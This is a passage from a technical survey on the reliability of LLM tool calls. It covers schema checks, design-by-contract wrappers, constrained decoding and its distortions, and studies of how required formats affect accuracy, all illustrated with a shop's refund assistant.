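The watt-tool model was the most accurate of the 18, and half of its errors could pass a schema check. The last column is slightly too high as a measure of what schemas cannot catch, because a stricter schema that lists the allowed values would catch some of the wrong values. The results also come from open models on short, tidy tasks. For newer models, the closest evidence is the wrong charges and refunds that Rabanser and colleagues found.

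Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a more direct test by enforcing the schema on three small models, using a decoder that blocks any token that would break it. Qwen3-8B went from 84.5% valid calls to 100%, but its correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement didn't change their accuracy of about 55%. Verma suggests that Qwen's small gain came from calls that had the right content but were badly formatted. The samples were small, at 40 tasks per category in each of five runs. The absolute scores also depend heavily on the set-up, since Yeats and colleagues measured 96% for Qwen3-8B on the same category of tasks. The comparison with and without enforcement is more trustworthy than either score.

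Verma also measured how often each model made no call when none of the tools fitted the request. Qwen3-8B did so 91.5% of the time, Llama 79% and Mistral 46%. If a customer only asks how long refunds take, a model like this Mistral might issue a refund, and the call could still be valid under the schema.

Gurram tested what happens when a tool call contains a valid but wrong argument. The test program swapped one argument in an agent's first tool call for another that the schema also allowed, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days away. Each run was compared with an untouched run of the same task by the same model. Over 1,085 pairs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among the pairs where the altered run's calls all executed without a schema error, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents could have noticed that the result was for the wrong city or date and tried again,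 but in 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

The models were older ones such as GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini, and the prompt didn't show them the argument schemas, which explains some of the high error rate in the untouched runs. Newer models may recover more often, but recovery comes too late for a refund because the money has already gone to the card.

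A panel of three language models, scoring the same 1,085 pairs, missed most of the rise in errors, putting it at 2.5 points instead of 22. The panel had only a description of each task to compare the answers with, so it couldn't determine which temperature or appointment was correct. Gurram's validator recomputed the correct result from the simulated tools, but a live shop can't compute what a customer intended.

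Another option is to check the model's internal activations. Yeats and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these activations whether a call was wrong. The probes generally ranked a wrong call above a correct one more than 80% of the time, and they partly worked on types of error that weren't in their training data. Using them to gate refunds would be expensive because they also flag many correct calls. When set to catch 90% of the wrong calls, they flagged about 34% of the correct ones in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion. Even at the 34% rate, staff would have to review about 390 of 1,000 calls to find 81 of 90 errors. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which API customers don't have.

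### Reworded requests and changed tools

Function calling makes prompt sensitivity easier to measure because a program can compare two function calls field by field, whereas two paragraphs of prose can differ in many harmless ways. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025), by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, applies this idea by requiring a paraphrased request to produce an equivalent call.

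Studies disagree on how much rewording a request reduces models' accuracy. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found a drop of 13% to 19% when they rephrased requests or changed the set of tools. Zhou and colleagues themselves tested 21 models, most of them open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and found that typos and paraphrases in the request or the tool descriptions reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

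Scoring may explain part of the difference. Many of the errors in the 2025 study were mismatched argument values, and a strict scorer counts "the office" and "Office" as different. A program that looks the value up would be just as strict, but the model could avoid the mismatch if the schema listed the values to choose from. The newer figure is also an average, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

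A customer's rewording can do more than paraphrase a request. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) includes requests with vague quantities, a second goal, or a late revision that contradicts an earlier instruction. If a customer says "Refund the kettle, or actually no, the toaster", the correct refund is for the toaster, but a schema would accept either item's order number.

The model also reads the tool declarations as text, and changes to them can matter more than changes to the request. Zhou and colleagues gave tools misleading notes about cost or speed and added near-duplicates with suffixes such as "_Fast". Accuracy fell by roughly 40%. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested changes that happen in ordinary maintenance, using 300 dialogues with the model Qwen3.5-9B. Outdated examples in the descriptions lowered the score by 1.3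 points and renamed arguments lowered it by 0.7, but these drops amount to two to four dialogues and could be noise. Adding one tool with a similar description lowered the score by 4.7 points.

The result for descriptions offers limited reassurance because each of those tasks originally had only one tool to choose from, so a changed description couldn't lead the model to choose another. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) rewrote descriptions to be longer, shorter, more formal or more casual. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, it found that small edits can dramatically change which tool a model chooses.

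A designer can mostly remove this part of the risk. The shop writes its own tool declarations, so it can freeze them and compare them with an approved copy, as it does with a template. It should rerun its tests whenever somebody adds a tool, even if the existing tools haven't changed.

### Contracts that check and repair

Several of these checks can go into one wrapper around the model. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) adapts Meyer's design by contract to do this. The programmer declares typed data models for the input and output, with conditions on their fields, similar to refinement types checked at run time. The layer first checks the input's types, then runs the preconditions, which are functions that return true or raise an error with an explanation. Next, the model generates an output that must fit the declared type, and the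 layer runs the postconditions on it. When a check fails, the layer can send the model the error message, along with the errors from earlier attempts, and ask for a corrected version, up to a set number of retries.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues found evidence that this kind of repair helps. After they changed the tools, Qwen3.5-9B got 71.7% of the dialogues right, and specific error messages from a validator raised this to 81.3%. Simply asking again gave 72.7% in a separate run. On 200 Berkeley tasks, repair raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%, and the researchers never saw it break a correct call. The benefit depends on the model. Llama-4-Scout often left out the name of the tool, and repair recovered only one of the 11 calls that the changes had broken.

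Repair starts only when a check fails, so it can't help with a call that is valid but wrong. The validator could detect nearly all the errors that the changed tools caused. In about three in ten of the tasks that the model had already failed before the changes, its call passed the schema check (20 of 63 dialogues and 11 of 39 Berkeley tasks). Strict matching of text values may have inflated these counts.

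A repair can also make an error harder to see. Suppose a customer bought a $34 kettle and a $60 blender in separate orders and asks for a refund on the blender, but the model enters the kettle's order number by mistake. The check rejects the call because $60 is more than the customer paid for that order. The model then uses the error message to lower the amount to $34, every check passes, and the shop refunds the wrong item. A safer design would let the model fix errors of form, such as a misspelled field name, but send any failed check on the order or amount to the customer or to staff.

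Leoveanu-Condrei defines a success probability for a contract as the share of N independent runs in which every check passes:

P = (number of runs in which all checks pass) / N

The paper gives no measured value for it. To simplify reporting, it proposes grouping the checks into families and multiplying the pass rates of the families as if they were independent, while acknowledging that they may not be. With pass rates p₁ to pₖ, the true probability can lie anywhere in this range:

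max(0, 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₖ)]) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ)

If three families each pass 95% of the time, multiplying their pass rates gives 85.7%, while the true rate at which all three pass together is between 85% and 95%. A confusing message tends to spoil several fields at once, so failures probably cluster, which would make the product a cautious underestimate. Anyone who has done the N runs can avoid this error by counting how often all the checks passed together.

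A bigger problem is that P measures only what the contract checks. Leoveanu-Condrei proposes that two agents that satisfy the same contract are functionally equivalent with respect to that contract. If the contract checks only types, ownership and amounts, an assistant that always refunds the order the customer meant and one that always refunds the most recent order could both score 100%.

The layer's fallback also needs care, because the wrapped function always runs at the end, whether or not the contract held, and the programmer chooses what it returns after a failure. It can return a safe default of the right type or the model's raw output. Leoveanu-Condrei presents this as a way to keep a system running by dropping from verified operation to best effort. That is reasonable for a summary or a draft email. In the refund assistant, raw output after a failed contract could be a call for somebody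 else's order, so the default should be no refund and a message to staff. The payment function should also repeat its own checks on ownership and amount, since nothing in the call it receives shows whether that call passed the contract or came through the fallback.

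## What does constrained decoding guarantee?

As the model writes a tool call, constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the schema. A wrapper checks the call only after the model has written it, so if the call is badly formed, the model has to try again.

### Masking one token at a time

Constrained decoding adds a second program, the grammar engine, which decides which tokens the decoder may pick as the model writes:

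1. Before generation starts, the engine translates the schema into a grammar and compiles the grammar into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text and keeps track of where it stands in the grammar.
2. At each step, the engine works out the allowed tokens. A token is allowed if the text so far plus that token can still grow into a complete valid output.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
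4. The decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
5. The engine updates its state, and the process repeats until the model produces its end token, which the engine allows only when the text is complete.

Let L be the set of valid outputs and x the text so far. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the set of allowed tokens in a way that amounts to

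A(x) = { t : there is some y for which x t y is in L }

If p(t | x) is the model's own probability for token t, the masked probability is

q(t | x) = p(t | x) / Σ p(v | x), summed over all v in A(x), if t is in A(x), and 0 otherwise

Suppose the refund assistant has reached the "reason" field, where the schema lists four values. The model's probabilities are 0.60 for "broken", 0.30 for "damaged", 0.06 for "late", 0.03 for "wrong" and 0.01 for "never" (treating each word as one token). "Broken" isn't on the list, so the engine blocks it. Dividing the other four probabilities by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.75 for "damaged", 0.15 for "late", 0.075 for "wrong" and 0.025 for "never". The most likely result is now "damaged", which the payment function accepts.

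Most engines use a lexer to group characters into units, such as a number or a quoted string, and a parser to check the order of those units. The parser keeps a stack of unclosed brackets because JSON objects can be nested and every bracket must be matched.

A model's tokens don't line up with the lexer's units, which makes constrained decoding engines hard to write. One token may close a string and the object around it, while another holds half a field name. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) handle this by precomputing a table that lists, for every lexer state and model token, the sequences of units the token could produce. They also found bugs in existing engines, including some that made an engine block tokens it should have allowed.

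Slowness used to be a serious objection to constrained decoding. A naive engine runs the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step, which means about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. Li and colleagues' engine sorts all possible parser stacks into classes beforehand and stores a mask for each class, so it examines the stack only once per step. They report that generation runs at close to its unconstrained speed, although preparing a complex grammar can take a long time.

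### The guarantee and its exceptions

If the engine enforces the schema exactly and the model reaches its end token, the output is in L. This holds because every allowed token leaves at least one way to finish, and the end token becomes available only when the text is complete. In Hoare's notation:

{the engine supports the schema} generate {the output is in L}

This precondition is decidable and sufficient, and it is broad because it places no restriction on the customer's message. But like any schema check, it guarantees only the form of the output.

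Like any Hoare triple, this one covers only runs that finish. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the company's documentation for the feature, describes how a run can fail to finish in its older JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. If no instruction in the prompt asks for JSON, the model may produce blank space until it reaches the token limit. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* covers the equivalent feature for Claude. Both companies promise replies that match the developer's schema, with exceptions:

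| Exception | What the program receives | What the refund program should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses for safety reasons | A "refusal" field from OpenAI, or a "refusal" stop reason from Anthropic | Pay nothing and pass the chat to staff |
| The reply reaches the token limit | An incomplete reply, marked as such | Discard it and retry with a higher limit |
| A listed value has different capital letters (Anthropic only) | An apparently normal reply | Ignore capitals when comparing |
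| The schema uses an unsupported feature | An error instead of a reply | Change the schema and check the rest in code |

A refusal from Anthropic arrives with HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, so a program that checks only the status would try to read the refusal as a refund. If a reply is cut off at "amount: 3" when the model was writing 34, a strict parser rejects it, but a lenient one that adds the missing brackets would produce a valid refund of $3. OpenAI lets programs read the fields of a call while the model is still writing them, which is useful for filling in a web page, but a program should wait until the call is complete before making a payment.

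Providers support different schema features, which affects even the small refund schema because it limits the amount to a range. OpenAI can enforce a range during generation, except on fine-tuned models. Anthropic rejects a schema that contains one, though its software libraries can transform the schema before sending it and validate the reply afterwards. Neither company lists if-then rules among its supported features. A designer can often express such a rule as a choice between two object shapes, in this case one for parcels that never arrived and one for everything else.

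A developer who gets an error at least knows that a rule isn't in force. Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies, accepts the keyword "default" in a schema but doesn't enforce it, according to AWS's documentation. A developer who relies on a default of "return first" might not learn this until a reply contains something else.

If the shop's schema lists only the current customer's refundable orders, Anthropic has to compile a new grammar for each new list, which delays the first request that uses it. Anthropic then keeps the grammar for 24 hours after its last use. It also tells developers not to put protected health information in schemas, because it stores schemas with weaker protection than messages, so a pharmacy couldn't list a patient's prescriptions this way.

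OpenAI warns that the model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent values. It suggests telling the model to return empty values then, which works only if the schema allows them. For the list of orders, a "none of these" option serves this purpose.

### How many real schemas can engines handle?

The guarantee assumes that the engine enforces the schema exactly, but engines often fail to do so for complicated schemas. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub projects, Kubernetes configuration files and function-calling data, and tested six engines on all but the easiest and hardest groups. An engine's declared coverage is the share of schemas that it accepts without an error. Its empirical coverage is the share for which the output also passed an ordinary schema validator.

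Each open-source engine produced one output per schema, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters at temperature 0. OpenAI and Gemini ran their own models, so their results aren't directly comparable with the others. The table covers the function-calling schemas and a group of large GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields each.

| Engine | Function calling: accepted | Function calling: valid output | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid output |
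|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama alone) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

The refund tool has three fields, so it is much closer to the first group, where every engine did reasonably well. Most engines accepted many large schemas that they then failed to satisfy. Some of those failures were timeouts. The test allowed 40 seconds for compiling and 40 for generating, and Outlines in particular often ran out of time. OpenAI accepted very few schemas, but it nearly always satisfied the ones it accepted.

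OpenAI's pattern of failure is better for a designer who wants a guarantee, because when an engine rejects a schema, the developer finds out before any customer does. An engine that accepts a schema but enforces only part of it gives a false guarantee without warning. Geng and colleagues call such an engine under-constrained, and tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories but let invalid output through in 38, while Guidance had compile errors in 25 and let invalid output through in one. Some engines allow some invalid output on purpose. Li and colleagues explain that SynCode looks at only the first two grammar units in each token, which saves parsing time but admits certain invalid tokens.

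Running an ordinary validator on the finished output takes little extra work and catches invalid output that the engine lets through. The guarantee then depends on the validator, and the engine serves to make failures rare. Validation doesn't help with the opposite fault, where an over-constrained engine blocks values that the schema permits. If the engine blocks the right order number, the model may substitute a different valid number, and the validator will accept it.

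These coverage figures date from early 2025, so a team choosing an engine now should run its own schemas through the current version.

### Valid calls with missing or empty content

A more recent test found perfect validity on simple schemas. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters 14 tasks, including reading a receipt and calling functions. Without constraints, each model's outputs matched the schema on between 78.6% (11 of 14) and 100% of the tasks. With either Outlines or XGrammar, every output matched. The study is a small, single-author preprint with hand-written tasks, and the unconstrained models produced only eight invalid outputs in total.

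Some of the repaired outputs were also correct. Two of the models had written receipt prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Once the engine blocked the text, the models wrote the right numbers.

Other mistakes remained under constrained decoding. One task required two function calls, a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without constraints. The constraints didn't prevent this because the schema accepted a list of one or more calls. The 1-billion-parameter Llama made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

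A stricter schema could require two calls with OpenAI, but not with Anthropic, which accepts only 0 or 1 as the minimum length of a list. But a model with no second call to make would then have to write one anyway, perhaps with contents like that email's. For refunds, the designer can't set the number in advance, because it depends on how many items the customer is complaining about.

Chavan also scored content. The 1-billion-parameter Llama's average rose from 0.771 to 0.986 out of 1 under XGrammar, a far larger gain than the 5.5 points Verma measured for Qwen3-8B. Scoring probably explains part of the difference. In Chavan's function-calling tasks, half of the score was for choosing the right functions and half for including the required arguments, whatever their values, so the email with the bare list numbers received full marks.

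### How masking skews the model's choices

Masking can also change which valid outputs the model produces. The mask depends only on whether a token can lead to a valid output, not on how likely the model is to produce one after choosing that token. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with strings of five binary digits.

The grammar allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 1 + 16 = 17 valid strings out of 32. Without the constraint, the model is equally likely to choose 0 or 1 for each digit, so every string has probability 1/32. If the constraint only removed the invalid strings, the 17 valid ones would stay equally likely, at 1/17 each. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, because both digits can lead to a valid string. After a 0, the mask forces four more zeros.

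| Output | Model alone | Invalid strings removed | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 strings that start with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the 15 invalid strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Kanghee Park, Loris D'Antoni and others proposed in 2024, aims for the third column. Its target is the model's own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to the valid ones:

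p(x | L) = p(x) / Σ p(x′), summed over all x′ in L, for each x in L

To sample from this one token at a time, a decoder needs another quantity. Let F(x t) be the probability that the model, writing freely after x and t, would end with a valid output. The correct probability of t is then proportional to

p(t | x) × F(x t)

In the binary example, F is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. Multiplying each by the model's probability of 1/2 gives 1/32 and 1/2, which rescale to the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17. Masking in effect replaces every nonzero F with 1.

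The same thing can happen on the refund form. Suppose a customer writes that the kettle's lid is cracked and doesn't fit. The model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6, mainly because "wrong lid" is a natural phrase, and "damaged" 0.4. The only listed reason that begins with "wrong" is "wrong item", and the model would continue "wrong" with "item" 10% of the time. Masking forces that continuation, so "wrong item" comes out 60% of the time. The model's original probabilities for the two full reasons are 0.06 (0.6 × 0.1) and 0.40, which rescale to 13% for "wrong item" and 87% for "damaged".

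With four listed reasons, a program could compute this exactly by scoring all four, but it can't score every output of a grammar that allows a large number of them. A parser can check whether a valid continuation exists without running the model, but F requires the total probability of all valid continuations, so the decoder would have to run the model on every one. Rejection sampling avoids this sum by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs. The remaining outputs have exactly the right distribution. This is fast when most outputs are valid, but if only one in 1,000 is, it takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and a program with a fixed limit on attempts may not get a valid output.

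Recent corrections estimate F instead. ASAp, the algorithm from the 2024 work, records the dead ends it reaches and steers later samples away from them, so it has to keep sampling to improve. SHIM, which Özgü and colleagues introduced in August 2026, learns beforehand. It collects 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar, labels each valid or invalid, and trains a small classifier to predict validity from the lexer state, the parser state and the next token. The decoder then multiplies each masked probability by the classifier's estimate. Blocked tokens still have a probability of zero, so the guarantee about form is unaffected.

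Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for short logical formulas, using KL divergence (zero for identical distributions) to measure distance from the target distribution. The simpler version of SHIM came closer to the target than plain masking on 12 of the 14, and its average divergence was less than a quarter of masking's. It took 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It did better than masking on three of four database queries and worse on the other. These tests measured speed and fidelity to the model, not whether the outputs were right.

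Designers don't always want fidelity to the model, because an output's probability is an imperfect guide to its quality, as Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) point out in *GrammarRL*. In their illustration, a grammar blocks "great" and "huge", and the most probable remaining word, "real", leads to "real disaster" where "major success" was correct. Their method changes the model instead of the decoder, by training it on outputs it generates under the mask. An output earns one reward if a frozen copy of the model gives it high probability, and another if that copy can reconstruct the input from it. On three tasks with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over always taking the most probable allowed token. Training with only one of the rewards could leave a model worse than before.

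SHIM has to run inside the decoder and GrammarRL adds trained weights to the model, so both need more control than a shop has over a hosted model. But a designer can bound the distortion without either. Suppose a share ε of the model's unconstrained outputs would be invalid. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid output, because at every step it divides by a number no greater than 1. Removing the invalid outputs and rescaling the rest never lowers it either. So masking and removal both keep the model's original probabilities for valid outputs and add a total of ε, distributed differently. The probabilities they give to any set of outputs, such as all refunds for the kettle, can therefore differ by at most ε.

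In the binary example, ε is 15/32, or 47%, and the error on 00000 is 44 percentage points, so the distortion is nearly as large as it could be. In Verma's test, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls every time without masking, so masking could distort almost nothing. At temperature 0, a correct mask doesn't change a reply that was already valid.

A designer can keep ε small by describing the format in the prompt, so that most of the model's probability is already on allowed tokens. Anthropic's constrained decoding feature does this automatically by adding a system prompt that explains the expected format. Because this changes the prompt, a team that turns the feature on should rerun the tests on its template.

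## Does requiring a format make answers worse?

Describing the format in the prompt limits how much masking can distort the model's output, but it also gives the model another instruction to follow. If either the instruction or the mask worsens the model's reasoning, the refund assistant could write perfectly formed calls that are wrong more often than its answers in plain prose would be.

### The 2024 study and its critics

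Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, put the same questions to five models of that year, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. They compared plain-text answers with three ways of getting a format:

- The prompt asked for JSON, XML or YAML with a reasoning field and an answer field.
- JSON mode forced the reply to be JSON.
- The model answered in plain text and then converted its own answer.

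Requiring a format often lowered scores on reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.6% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems in plain text and 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON. Letting the model answer in plain text and then converting the answer to the required format barely lowered most models' scores. On classification tasks, requiring a format often helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the right diagnosis from 49 diseases 41.6% of the time in plain text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suspect that narrowing the set of possible answers reduces errors.

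At least one of the largest losses came from the order of the fields. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in plain text and 1.8% in JSON mode. All of its JSON-mode replies put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model had to answer before reasoning. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with an enforced schema, and it scored within 3 points of its plain-text score on all three reasoning tasks.

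The main objections came from .txt, a company that builds tools for structured generation. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt points out that one JSON-mode prompt told LLaMA 3 to "use the tool" without describing a tool, listing any fields or mentioning JSON. He also objects to how Tam and colleagues extracted the final answers, which was with a second language model. The measured score depended heavily on the extraction method. On one set of recorded plain-text replies, accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the second model and 61% with Kurt's more flexible patterns.

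Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on LLaMA 3 with better prompts, and structured output scored 1 to 4 points higher than unstructured. His employer has an interest in that result, but the flawed prompt is in the study's published data. Another post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, accepts his objections about LLaMA 3 but still reaches the conclusion in its title.

The two sides partly measured different things. On the letters task, Kurt used the same JSON prompt with and without the mask, which isolates the effect of masking. Tam and colleagues compared plain text with JSON, which changes the prompt as well.

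### Separating the request from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two effects separately. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, although the writing test used only LaTeX. They define the format tax as a model's score in free text minus its score in the required format, and their central comparison has three conditions:

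1. The prompt contains only the task, and the model answers freely.
2. The prompt also describes the format and gives examples.
3. The prompt is the same as in condition 2, and a grammar engine masks invalid tokens.

The change from condition 1 to 2 is the loss from asking for a format, and the change from 2 to 3 is the loss from masking. Correct answers counted even if they broke the format. For mathematics, Lee and colleagues replaced their parser with a language model as judge, which cut the measured loss from 10.1 points to 6.6. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from the scoring, and Hua and colleagues found a similar scoring effect for prompt templates.

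In the six open-weight models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format they checked. In 36 of those, the effect appeared with the prompt alone.

Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% and barely changed average accuracy, although the bound in the previous section allowed a change of as much as 44 points. Some effects were larger than the average. For mathematics in JSON, the six models lost about 7 points without masking and about 11 with it.

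Requiring a format may make answers worse because it changes how much the model writes. In Lee and colleagues' tests, 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question. Where the length changed most, more than 40% of the answers that had been right in free text became wrong. Overall, about a quarter did, with or without masking. Some of these switches are ordinary randomness, because the tests took only one sample per question at temperature 1, and a second free-text run would show how many.

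Writing got worse too. Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points, from 56.7, when it had to write directly in LaTeX. To check whether the judge was penalizing the markup itself, the researchers stripped it out and had the prose judged alone. The loss was then 7.8 points.

### Newer closed models

When the prompt asked for a format but no masking enforced it, three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than in free text, averaged over the three reasoning tasks. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models' results come from training on structured output or from something else, and they say four closed models are too few for a general conclusion.

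Masking in formats other than JSON sharply reduced the accuracy of one of these models. GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score was 88.9% in free text and slightly higher under masking in JSON, but it dropped by 59 points in XML and 29 in LaTeX. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which the grammar accepts, instead of calculating. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training for structured output probably covered JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars. A team that upgrades to a newer model in the same family could therefore lose most of its accuracy even though every output still parses.

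The refund assistant writes tool calls. Lee and colleagues say their results should not be extended to function calling, where the grammar encodes part of what makes a call correct. In Verma's test of tool calls, enforcing the schema left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly. The assistant picks an order and a reason from short lists, which resembles the classification tasks on which Tam and colleagues saw gains. But it also has to work out whether the shop's policy allows the refund, which is closer to the reasoning tasks.

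### A disagreement about masking

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about where the loss comes from. They tested older open models on MATH-500, the mathematics benchmark that Lee and colleagues also used.

| Model | No format | JSON requested: right | JSON requested: right and valid | JSON enforced by masking |
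|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

Asking for JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and masking lowered them by another 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues argue that the mask makes answers worse by forcing the model into an unlikely opening. A model that would naturally begin with a phrase like "The answer is" has to begin with a bracket instead, and everything it writes afterwards follows from that bracket.

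A payment function can use only answers that are both right and valid. If both middle columns come from the same prompt, the "right and valid" column shows that masking left the number of these answers about the same or slightly higher. The right answers in broken JSON disappeared, and masking seems to have replaced most of them with wrong answers in valid JSON. That can be worse for a program that retries broken replies.

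The two studies use different models, schemas and scoring, and any of these differences could explain why masking looks so much worse in one of them. In both studies, open models lose accuracy when they have to reason inside a format, and recover much of it when they can reason first.

### Reasoning first, formatting second

Reddy and colleagues call their method draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a draft with no required format. Then the same model, or a smaller one, reads the question and the draft and writes the structured output under the mask.

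In their example, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, and the schema has only an answer field. With masking alone, the model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. With a draft, it wrote 14, the value of x. The draft makes both the correct value and the required brackets and field names more probable, so the mask distorts the output less. When there are several drafts, the method can keep the one whose structured output needed the least forcing.

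Averaged over six models and four datasets, accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5% with this method. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen went from 47.6% to 58.6%, still below the 76.0% it scored with no required format. In a timed run with four of the models, the method took 13% to 46% longer than masking alone. Some of the gain comes from generating more tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen gained 23 points in the main test, but only 3.4 when each method had 600 tokens in total.

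Lee and colleagues tested a similar two-pass method on their open models. It significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two, but required a second call and roughly twice the tokens. Turning on hidden reasoning, which lets a model reason before the formatted reply, improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On writing, hidden reasoning didn't close the gap and sometimes widened it, while the two-pass method cut Qwen3-32B's loss from 6.8 points to 0.5. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combines both steps in one reply by letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches on the constraint.

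### Tool calls in plain language

If JSON is the problem, a designer could drop it from tool calls. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) gave a model a list of tools in ordinary language and told it to think briefly, then write the name of every tool followed by YES or NO. A simple parser reads the output and runs the chosen tools, and a later step writes the reply to the user.

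They compared this with each provider's built-in tool calling on ten models in two settings, customer service for a music venue and mental health support, with 16 invented user messages each. Two versions of the prompts and five repetitions brought the total to 6,400 trials. A trial succeeded only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Accuracy rose from 69.1% with built-in tool calling to 87.5%. Open models gained 26.1 points and closed ones 10.6, with GPT-5 going from 85.9% to 92.2%. The advantage shrank from 21.2 points to 15.4 when another model had reworded the prompts and tool descriptions.

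The study doesn't isolate the effect of JSON, because the new method also told the model to think first, made it consider every tool by name and moved the choice of tools into a separate step. Any of these changes could have produced the gain. The YES/NO list is also a strict format, since a program can check that each tool appears exactly once, followed by YES or NO. None of the tools took arguments, so a YES to "refund" wouldn't specify which order to refund or how much.

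*Heard Enough to Act* (2026) tests tool calls with arguments in systems that listen to a speaker. The calls matched the expected one exactly 17.3% of the time when the speech model wrote the JSON itself, and 53.6% of the time when it only transcribed the request and a separate text model wrote the call. The text model had 235 billion parameters, so its size may explain part of the gain, although one with 30 billion scored at most 4.3 points lower.

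### What the checks still cover

In all of these methods, the schema applies only to the final output. The draft is free text, so a valid call may not match the draft. Reddy and colleagues tested four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found that 72.9% to 83.6% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, so the formatting step lost roughly one in six to one in four. It corrected at most 3.3% of the wrong drafts.

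Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that the second pass sometimes changes the answer. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher after reformatting than it did in free text. Copying the answers faithfully couldn't have raised the score unless the scorer had missed some of them in the free text.

In the refund assistant, the model might decide in its draft to refund the kettle but put the toaster's order number in the call, and the call would still pass every check. Putting the reasoning inside the schema as a text field doesn't help, because the schema checks only that the field contains text. The designer could tell the model to end its draft with the order number on its own line, and have ordinary code compare that number with the one in the call. This catches copying errors, but not cases where the model misread the customer's message and chose the wrong order in its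 draft.

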